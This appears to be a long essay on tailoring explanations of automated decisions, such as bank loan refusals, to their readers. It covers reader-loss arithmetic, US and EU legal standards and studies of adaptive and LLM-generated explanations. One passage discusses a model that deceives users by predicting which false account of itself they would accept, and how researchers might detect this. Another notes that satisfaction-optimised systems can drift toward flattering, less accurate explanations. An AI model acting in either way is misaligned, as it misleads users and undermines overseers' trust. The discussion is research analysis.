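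One experiment compared an exhaustive report with one that focused on unfinished tasks and the locations needed to complete them. On 13 task states from a simulated hospital game, the focused report preserved more estimated value per token (a word or part of a word). No successor read either report, so the experiment doesn't show which one people would have understood better. The scoring also depends on assumptions about the reader, because how much searching a fact saves her depends on what she would otherwise have to look for.

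### How much to put in the letter

The algorithm guarantees an answer for listeners who take in everything they hear, but real readers of a bank's letter may give up or lose track as it gets longer. A simple calculation shows how this changes the choice.

Suppose that half of the refused applicants are like Ana, 30% are like Ben and 20% are like Cleo. The bank can send the debt figure alone, the figure and the rule, or the figure, the rule and the purpose of the limit. Each part added after the first loses a share *l* of the readers who would otherwise have understood. The shares of applicants who understand what they wanted to know are then:

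- 0.5 with one part,
- 0.8(1 − *l*) with two parts,
- (1 − *l*)² with three parts.

| Readers lost per added part | Figure only | Figure and rule | Figure, rule and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 72% | 81% |
| 30% | 50% | 56% | 49% |
| 40% | 50% | 48% | 36% |

Three parts are better than two if (1 − *l*)² > 0.8(1 − *l*), which means *l* is below 0.2. Two parts are better than one if 0.8(1 − *l*) > 0.5, which means *l* is below 0.375. So the bank should send all three parts if *l* is below 0.2, two parts if it is between 0.2 and 0.375, and only the debt figure if it is above 0.375.

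In general, an extra part is worth including if *l* is smaller than the share of the letter's potential audience that the part brings in. Of every 100 applicants, the rule about the 40% limit brings in 30 of a potential 80, a share of 0.375, and the purpose brings in 20 of a potential 100, a share of 0.2.

If *l* is above zero, none of the three letters explains the refusal to every applicant, even if the bank can read minds. Besold and Uckelman are then right that no fixed answer can. The reason is that the applicants differ and have limited patience, and privacy isn't part of the calculation.

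The totals also don't show who gains and who loses. At *l* = 0.1, of every 100 applicants, adding the purpose to a two-part letter helps about 16 who are like Cleo, but about 7 who are like Ana or Ben no longer understand. The bank might think this is a good exchange, but some people now fail to understand their refusal because the letter also answers someone else's question. If the bank wanted to avoid leaving out any group completely, it would always send three parts, because nobody like Cleo understands the shorter letters.

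Real letters won't fit the model exactly, because it assumes that every part is equally hard and that every group loses the same share of readers. A good layout could lower *l*, for example by putting the debt figure first so that Ana can stop there. The bank could estimate *l* by randomly giving applicants like Ana either the one-part or the two-part letter. Both contain the figure she needs, so any difference in understanding would come from the extra part.

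### Whether more information loses readers

Studies of AI explanations don't give a value for *l*, and they disagree about whether extra information does harm. *Incremental XAI* (2024) describes how it might, since an explanation that uses more factors can match the system more closely but gives the user more to remember. In an experiment on apartment prices by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people predicted a model's prices better when its formula used two facts rather than eight.

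In *Better Together?* (2024), a study of how novices discuss AI systems, participants complained that the many complicated texts were "very difficult". One said, "I understand every single word, but I don't understand the context." A readability score would not detect this problem, since the individual words caused no trouble.

*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024), however, cites an experiment in which specialists understood a model's wrong predictions better after several explanations in sequence than after one. Each added part may hinder specialists less than it would bank customers, because specialists already know the field.

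*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* found that people reported less mental demand and effort after receiving explanations than before, with no clear difference between the three formats tested. This is evidence against the idea that any explanation is a burden. But the study compared some explanation with none, so a bank can learn little from it about whether to add a third part to a letter that already has two. Practice may also account for some of the change, as it may for the study's trust ratings.

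Extra material in an explanation can help people with one task and hurt them with another. In *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024), a product team redesigned a game-playing AI's explanations to suit people whom the original version had left out. People who used the explanations more scored higher on understanding how the AI worked. But those who relied on one new explanation, a list of the AI's top five moves, to predict its next move sometimes did worse. A bank that measured only one of these effects could easily mistake the addition for a clear success or a clear failure.

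### Public standards

Legislators and courts can't wait until someone has measured *l* for every letter, so they set a standard that a firm can try to meet before it knows who the reader is. The standard could concern what the firm disclosed, what an ordinary person could understand, or what the actual reader understood.

In the United States, whether a lender has adequately explained a credit refusal depends mainly on what it disclosed. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the principal reasons. It isn't enough to say that the refusal followed the lender's internal standards or that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, and saying only that an algorithm rejected her would probably not be enough either.

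The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help her. The second remark amounts to a guess about *l*. One of the reasons on the regulation's sample form is "excessive obligations in relation to income". If the lender gave this same valid reason to all three applicants, Ana would learn that her debt was the problem, though not by how much, Ben would have grounds to drop his theory about the self-employed, and Cleo would learn nothing.

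EU data protection law puts more weight on understanding. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the automated decision. The *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2025) rejects both a bare algorithm and a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

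"Enable" means that the firm has to make understanding possible, but doesn't have to prove that this customer did understand. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, information is intelligible if an average member of the intended audience would understand it. The test is therefore closest to what an ordinary person among the firm's customers could understand. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that if the firm thinks the information includes a trade secret, it has to submit the matter to an authority or court, which will balance the interests on both sides. An official may then see more of the procedure than the customer does.

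Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including credit scoring, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also believe that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, so her own view helps determine whether she has the right. But the article doesn't make her understanding the test of whether the firm has complied, and "clear and meaningful" most naturally refers to what an ordinary affected person could follow.

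Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force and postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the obligations in sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as employment and access to essential services. Provisions that the amendment did not postpone still apply from August 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

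Article 86, which gives the right to an explanation, is in Chapter IX, so its start date appears unchanged and the right seems to apply already. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III. A bank might argue that until December 2027 there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover.

None of these three rules tests what the individual customer understood. This makes them workable, because a firm can check its letter in advance and treat its customers equally. But a bank can also comply fully without having explained its decision to the customer who complains. A standard audience serves the same purpose here as it did for Povich, but lawmakers and courts choose it.

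### Whether there should be a right to an explanation

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Elanor Taylor (2023) doubts that a right to an explanation can deliver what people want from it. Taylor begins with four reasons for wanting explanations of automated decisions. Explanations make the decisions more transparent and help people judge whether the decisions are fair, pursue their own goals and notice harm to society.

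These purposes call for different answers. Taylor assumes that an explanation should name something that made a difference to the decision, at a level of detail that suits the person asking. An applicant who learns that her short loan history led to a refusal knows what to work on. Someone judging the bank's fairness also needs to know why loan history counts. The bank may use it as a sign of responsible borrowing, or only because people with long loan histories tend to be wealthy. A letter that served both purposes would have to include at least that reason as well.

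Taylor then raises three problems. In complex systems, it may be impossible to find out what made the difference, although she calls this an open empirical question. It doesn't help to say that an ideal observer could find out, because the reasons for wanting explanations concern actual people.

This problem doesn't arise for a rule as simple as the 40% limit, but Taylor's next one does. People sometimes want to know the reasons for a decision in the sense in which a person has reasons, and Taylor thinks it may make no sense to ask a program for these. Cleo is asking for reasons of this kind. The program that refused her has no purpose in applying the limit, but the bank does, so her question has an answer that someone at the bank has to give. Taylor accepts that a system may have reasons "by proxy" in this way, and points out that companies often keep them secret.

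Taylor's remaining problem is that showing explanations are valuable isn't enough to establish a right to them, because their value also has to justify the burden of providing them. She thinks that taking the case for explanations seriously would mean examining banks, schools and governments far more closely than anyone ever examined bank managers. The existing rules avoid much of this burden by requiring only, for example, the "principal reasons" or the "main elements", but an applicant may be unable to judge from these whether the bank was fair.

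A weaker duty could survive Taylor's objection. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, argues that people who build and use such systems have a duty to make them explicable unless a stronger consideration overrides it. For example, an emergency may leave no time for a detailed explanation, and an exhaustive one may reveal sensitive personal information. These are further drawbacks of adding parts to an answer, which also loses readers. Cheon also thinks the duty is owed both to the people who make decisions with a system and to those affected by the decisions, so the loan officer is another reader whose needs differ from those of Ana, Ben and Cleo.

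Taylor recommends judging opaque systems by their outcomes, so that people can object to a system that consistently favours the rich even if no one can explain how it does so. A regulator can compare the results for different groups, so nobody has to write a letter that every applicant can follow. This would probably serve fairness and help prevent social harm quite well. It is less clear how it would help individuals pursue their own goals, and Taylor admits that a full proposal would have to show this. A regulator could use statistics about who gets loans to show that the 40% limit is unfair, but Ana couldn't use them to find out that her own debt is at 46%.

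## Adapting the answer to the person

A clerk explaining a refusal in person can find out what the applicant already knows, offer an explanation, see how he responds and try again, so she doesn't need one answer that suits everybody. Systems that adapt their explanations work the same way. They form a model of the user, choose an answer, observe the response and revise the model.

Researchers have built such systems since the era of expert systems, which are programs that reason with rules collected from human specialists. J. L. Weiner's BLAH (1980) kept a separate record of what the user presumably knew and left those things out of its explanations. About a decade later, Alison Cawsey's EDGE, which explained electronic circuits, also let people interrupt with questions and revised its user model during the conversation, so it had a chance to correct a wrong first guess about the user.

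### One question first

The easiest way to form a user model is to ask the user. The bank could ask every refused applicant whether they most want to know the figures in the record, the bank's rule, or what the rule is for. If the replies are right for 90 in 100 applicants, and the bank gives each applicant only the part they chose, those 90 will understand what they wanted to know.

Whether this works better than a fixed letter depends on how many readers a longer letter loses. The table uses the same mix of applicants as before (50% like Ana, 30% like Ben, 20% like Cleo) and also shows the results if a fifth of them never reply to the question.

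| Readers lost per added part | Best fixed letter | Ask, and everyone replies | Ask, and the silent 20% get nothing | Ask, and the silent 20% get the best fixed letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96% | 90% | 72% | 91% |
| 10% | 81% | 90% | 72% | 88% |
| 30% | 56% | 90% | 72% | 83% |

If everyone replies, the fixed letter does better only when each added part loses fewer than about 5% of readers, because (1 − *l*)² is above 0.9 only when *l* is below 0.051. People who don't reply are a bigger problem. If each added part loses 10% of readers, a bank that asks and then sends nothing to those people does worse than one that never asked. If the bank sends them the fixed letter instead, asking does better whenever the question sorts people correctly more often than the fixed letter works for them, provided that the applicants who don't reply resemble the others.

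The question has other drawbacks. Everyone has to wait for an answer and spend time replying, including people who would have understood the first letter. Some applicants can't identify what they are missing. Ben suspects a rule against the self-employed and might ask for proof of it. Someone who has never heard of a debt-to-income ratio won't ask about one. An average of 90% could also mean that the question works for everyone like Ana or Ben but for only half of those like Cleo.

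A second round would raise the total to 95 if half of the ten people who got the wrong part wrote back and then got the right one.

### Which cause to mention

Once a speaker knows what a listener knows, she still has to choose what to say. *Listener Knowledge Structures Commonsense Explanation* (Machino, Shprints and Siegel, 2024) models this choice. In the model, the speaker works out how the listener would interpret each possible answer, then picks the one that would bring his beliefs about why the event happened closest to hers.

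Suppose Mary is explaining why the floor is wet. She is certain that it rained and that there is a hole in the roof. Bob knows about the hole but puts the chance of rain at 0.3. Telling him that it rained closes the gap between their beliefs, while telling him about the hole leaves him at 0.3, a gap of log₂(1/0.3) ≈ 1.74 bits on one common measure. Tom knows about the rain but not the hole, so the hole is the better answer for him.

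Machino and colleagues tested the model with stories that varied what the listener already knew. The model predicted well which of several contributing causes people judged to be the best explanation. This supports Besold and Uckelman's first premise as a description of how people explain things, at least where the story states what the listener knows. By contrast, Harding and colleagues' imagined speaker might leave a gap in the listener's beliefs if filling it didn't help the listener decide what to do.

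### A conversation with a guarantee

In real conversations, the explainer seldom knows at the start what the listener knows and has to learn it along the way. Luo, Studer and Dastani give a method for this in *Tailoring Explanations Through Conversation* and prove that it succeeds under certain assumptions.

They represent an explanation as a tree, with the claim at the root, the premises at the leaves and the steps of reasoning in between. The listener understands it if she can justify every premise and every step. She may be able to justify A, and also that A leads to B, without having concluded B. This fits the loan applicant who has all the code and data but hasn't worked out what follows from them.

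The system starts with the claim, the explanations that it can fully justify itself, and the set of states the listener might be in. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Discard any explanation with a part that the listener certainly can't justify.
2. From the rest, choose the explanation with the fewest parts that she might not be able to justify. If there is a tie, choose the one with the fewest steps.
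3. Ask her to mark each part 1 if she can follow it and 0 if she can't. A 1 on a conclusion means that she understands everything leading up to it.
4. Rule out every state in which she would have given different marks.
5. If any part got a 0, look for a further explanation of the point where she got stuck, and also for a different explanation of the original claim. Return to step 1.

In Luo and colleagues' example, a user who is ill asks a chatbot why she should drink more water. The chatbot replies that illness can cause fluid loss and that drinking replaces the fluid. She marks her illness 1, the fluid loss 0 and the conclusion 0. These marks show the chatbot that she is stuck on the step from illness to fluid loss, but not whether she follows the step from fluid loss to drinking, because a failure at the first step also produces a 0 at the second.

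The chatbot could explain at length why illness causes fluid loss, or it could start again and tell her that illness makes people thirsty, so she should drink more. Both steps of the second explanation are already known to be ones she can follow, so the chatbot chooses it, and she marks every part 1. Even if it were uncertain whether she could follow each of those two steps, the chatbot would make the same choice as long as the explanation of fluid loss had at least three such uncertain steps.

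Luo and colleagues prove that if the system has an explanation the listener can understand, the conversation will end with her able to justify the claim. The system has only finitely many explanations, and truthful feedback never rules out one that works, so the system must eventually reach one. The proof doesn't establish how many rounds this takes.

The proof assumes that listeners correctly report which steps they can follow, but research on tutoring gives little reason to expect that. Ana's case is also a problem for the method because she doesn't know her debt figure, and in this logic hearing a premise doesn't give her a justification for it. The bank would have to derive the figure from something she already accepts, such as her own loan statements. Luo and colleagues haven't tested the method on people.

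### Nods

In *SNAPE-PM*, Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp (2025) treat feedback as uncertain evidence. Their system explains the board game Quarto. It estimates how well the user understands each fact, along with the user's expertise, mental load, attentiveness and willingness to speak up. Users can click a smiley to show whether they are following, or type a question. If someone types more slowly than usual and deletes more, the system raises its estimate of mental load.

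The system updates these estimates with Bayes' rule. For each possible level of expertise *e*,

P(*e* now | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | *e*) × Σ P(*e* | *e*′) P(*e*′)

where *e*′ runs over the levels the user might have had a moment ago. The sum is the system's expectation before the feedback, and the first factor adjusts it. An earlier study had found that people who rated themselves as more expert gave more positive feedback, so a positive click raises the estimate of expertise.

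To choose its next remark, the system simulates how the conversation might continue. It can introduce a new fact, go further into an old one or answer a question. It can introduce a new fact as a plain statement or through a comparison with another game. If *E* is the estimated expertise, from 0 to 1, and *c* is the complexity of the fact, from 1 to 3, the expected levels of understanding are:

- plain statement: (1 + 0.5*E*/*c*) / 2
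- comparison: (1 + *E*²/*c*) / 2

The comparison is better than the plain statement when *E* is above 0.5. For a simple fact (*c* = 1) and a user with *E* = 0.8, the comparison scores 0.82 and the plain statement 0.70. For a user with *E* = 0.2, the plain statement is slightly better, at 0.55 against 0.52.

Robrecht and colleagues ran 140 explanations with each of five simulated users. The system needed an average of 135 turns to finish with a user that gave positive feedback 90% of the time when it reacted at all. It needed 482 with a user that gave negative feedback 70% of the time, and it also went back over old facts much more often.

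However, these users were random generators with fixed probabilities, so they couldn't understand anything. The system put the first one's expertise at 0.79 because that user kept sending positive feedback. The experiment therefore shows that the system responds to feedback, but it can't show that the explanations worked. A person who clicks the happy face out of politeness would have the same effect on the system as one who has understood.

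A designer can partly deal with this by choosing better evidence. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 50% chance that an applicant has understood its letter. If 90% of people who understand nod, but so do 60% of those who don't, a nod raises the probability that she has understood to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30) = 60%. The bank could instead ask how far her debt would have to fall. If 90% of those who understand get this right and only 10% of the others do, a correct answer raises the probability to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 90%. The correct answer is much better evidence of her epistemic state than the nod, though neither gives the bank access to it.

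### Explanations that two people build

Robrecht and colleagues belong to a research programme called Constructing Explainability, whose members think that the explainer and the explainee build an explanation together. One reason is that the question often changes as they do so. Ben first asks why the bank refused him. When he hears about the debt limit, he wants to know how the bank calculates a self-employed person's income, which he had no reason to ask before. A profile that the bank drew up beforehand couldn't have included this question, however much it recorded about his job and education.

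The listener also contributes by interrupting, guessing, and restating things in his own words, and a good explainer gives more or less help in response. In Luo and colleagues' method, by contrast, the original question stays fixed and the listener can only mark the parts of the answer.

This view fits everyday explanation well, but it doesn't extend to questions of cause. Ben and the clerk can settle together what he needs to know and how to put it. Whether his debt caused the refusal depends on the bank's program, whatever they agree.

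Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, apply a similar idea to explaining language models themselves. Interpretability researchers usually look inside a model and work out what it is doing. Kim and colleagues propose that the model should also teach people about itself over a long conversation. It would keep track of what each person knows and finds confusing, and offer help without being asked. They argue that a model that doesn't keep track of what its user understands has to rely on "luck or verbosity".

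One of their examples builds on work in which researchers taught chess grandmasters new concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program stronger than any human. A conversational version of this teaching could find out which ideas a player had nearly mastered and set puzzles just beyond them. Researchers would test whether the player had learned a concept by asking her to recognise it in new positions, and could also measure whether her play improved.

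This would work only if the model is honest and has accurate information about itself, and good teaching can't supply either. Kim and colleagues accept that inspection may be better for high-stakes uses if a model might be deceptive. Deception seems a greater danger here than with a fixed explanation, because a model that has information about a person's beliefs can also predict fairly well which false account she would accept. Kim and colleagues suggest questioning the model while researchers alter its internal states, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its account consistent with changes that the researchers can see.

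They also concede that models have little insight into why they perform well or badly. A model could therefore explain itself patiently and attentively but still give a mistaken account of how it works.

*Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a system that avoids much of this problem by splitting the work. A language model interprets the user's question and picks a suitable method from a fixed set, and ordinary software then runs that method on the actual decision model. If Ben asked whether he would have got the loan as an employee, such a system could change only his employment status and rerun the bank's program. The language model could still misinterpret his question, but the result would come from the bank's program.

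### Whether language models adapt well

Developers often adapt a language model's answers by adding instructions to its prompt. The system in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) tells the model to give novices detailed, step-by-step explanations without advanced jargon, to be brief and more technical with experts, and to write something in between for everyone else. This user model has only three levels, and the language model may not write at the level it is told to.

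*ELI-Why* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 can adapt explanations to the reader. The model answered 400 questions, such as why leaves change colour, for readers with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. People who didn't know the intended level identified it only about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They were right 79% of the time about explanations that the researchers had found on the web for 40 of the questions. Most of GPT-4's answers seemed to be for high-school readers. Its elementary versions were shorter and used fewer difficult words, but their average readability was still roughly that of high-school texts.

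In a second study, adults at each level of education judged whether an explanation taught them something new that they could connect with what they already knew. GPT-4's explanations did about 20% worse than those from the web, even though the researchers used only explanations that raters had matched to the right level. For physics graduates, only 19% of questions had an explanation that was both informative and written for their level. These results are people's own judgments, which may differ from what they learned. The GPT-4 version also dates from 2023, so newer models may do better.

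Independent readers had similar trouble in *Mind the Prompt* (2026), a study of explanations of task plans. In one of its two cases, they correctly identified 55% of the explanations written for experts in the field and 37% of those written for non-experts. But people's understanding tended to rise after the system adapted an explanation, so an adapted text can apparently help its reader without looking as if it was written for her.

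In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) measured comprehension directly. Fifty Americans without medical training each read three expert-written summaries of medical research. For three other topics, they first asked a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 at least three questions, and it then wrote a summary based on the conversation. Their average comprehension score was 9.03 with the expert summaries and 9.83 with the personalised ones. Twenty-seven people scored higher with the personalised summaries, and 13 scored lower.

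This is encouraging, but personalisation may not explain the whole result. Readers always saw the personalised summaries second, so they had already had practice. They had also talked about the research with the chatbot before reading them, and the two kinds of summary differed in length and style. Having another group talk to the chatbot and then read the expert summary would have shown how much the conversation alone contributed.

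The best-controlled evidence comes from *Learning from How Users Interpret*, which changed only the order of six sentences. Each of the 122 participants first wrote about four everyday situations, such as choosing a phone plan. A program used these texts to estimate how much weight the person gave to price, access, availability and three other kinds of information. It then ordered the sentences of new explanations to match. Everyone read one explanation in each of four orders.

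| What determined the order | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The reader's own earlier texts | 86.5% |
| A language model that had the reader's profile | 73.0% |
| Another reader's earlier texts | 66.0% |
| The average of all other readers | 63.9% |

The third row matters most. Those explanations went through the same procedure but with the wrong person's profile, and the advantage disappeared, so the benefit came from fitting this particular reader. However, a difference of 20 percentage points is remarkably large for a change of order alone, and each person answered only two questions per order, so someone should repeat the study before anyone relies on it. The language model, Mistral-7B, was also small, and in one of the four situations its order did better than the one from the reader's own texts.

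A chance to ask questions doesn't always help. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) had 42 people predict bicycle rentals using a deliberately flawed model and charts of how it worked. Some could also talk to an assistant, while others had a fixed list of questions and answers. Both groups beat the model, but the researchers found no difference between them in how well they predicted rentals, understood the model or spotted its errors. With so few people, they could have missed a moderate difference. Participants also made only modest use of the help, which limited how much the conversations could adapt to them.

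### Where the loop goes wrong

A wrong user model can leave a person worse off than no user model. If the bank mistakes Cleo for Ana and sends her only the debt figure, she learns nothing, whereas a longer standard letter might have answered her question. Systems are especially likely to make such mistakes when they infer what someone knows from facts that are easy to collect. Chan and colleagues compared 18 background characteristics of their readers with six outcomes, and none of the 108 correlations remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Fifty readers are too few to rule out real connections, but the result is a reason to be wary of guessing what Ana knows from her age or education.

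Rewarding satisfaction is more dangerous, because the system can seem to improve while its explanations get worse. In the same study, readers' ratings of the summaries barely correlated with their comprehension (.08 at most). Ratings from other language models are no safer. Ai and colleagues found that the models that rated their long machine-written explanations so highly used criteria that didn't penalise unnecessary complexity. If the bank adjusted its letters to what customers liked best, it might learn to tell each customer what they already suspected.

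This can't happen in the logic of Luo and colleagues, because the system may only use explanations that it can itself justify, and whatever it can justify is true. Language models have no such restriction. Chan and colleagues had five models write summaries with and without information about the reader, supplied in six ways, and checked what share of the explanations the models added could be confirmed in the medical literature. The automatic checker looked at only five short passages for each explanation, so an unconfirmed one may still be true, but the share was lower with reader information in all 30 combinations of model and method. For GPT-5.2 it fell from 64% to between 49% and 54%.

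### One decision, several accounts

When the bank tells Ana her debt figure and Ben the rule, it gives them different parts of one account. It would be a problem if the bank gave two people with identical files different causes, such as debt for one and irregular income for the other. Both might be satisfied with their letters and notice nothing wrong unless they compared them. An auditor can catch this by collecting all the explanations for decisions under the same rule and checking whether they can all be true together.

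A letter can also mislead even if everything in it is true. If a user model indicates that an applicant worries mostly about debt, the bank might leave out a missed payment that counted against her too, and she would reasonably conclude that the missed payment made no difference.

Kim and colleagues discuss the related problem that a conversation leaves nothing for people to compare or criticise. They propose that the model write a report at the end. But two people who had different conversations would get different reports. A bank would do better to keep one complete record of each decision, check it against the program, and write every letter from that record. Anyone who wanted to see the rest of the record could then ask for it.

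### What the system has to know about her

Adapting an explanation to a person requires information about them. The board-game system records how fast people type and how much they delete. The study of sentence order needed four pieces of each person's writing. Chan and colleagues asked people about their income, ethnicity and chronic illnesses, and used health websites they had recently visited to estimate what kind of writing they preferred. Chan and colleagues stress that much of the data others have used for this purpose, such as health records, is highly sensitive.

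A refused applicant has particular reason to be careful, because she would be giving this information to the organisation that has just turned her down. The bank could consult a record of what she doesn't understand about credit the next time she applies, or use it to sell her a more expensive loan. To avoid this, she might pretend to understand, which would make the user model less accurate. Asking her only what she wants to know is much less risky, and the bank can delete her reply once it has sent the letter.
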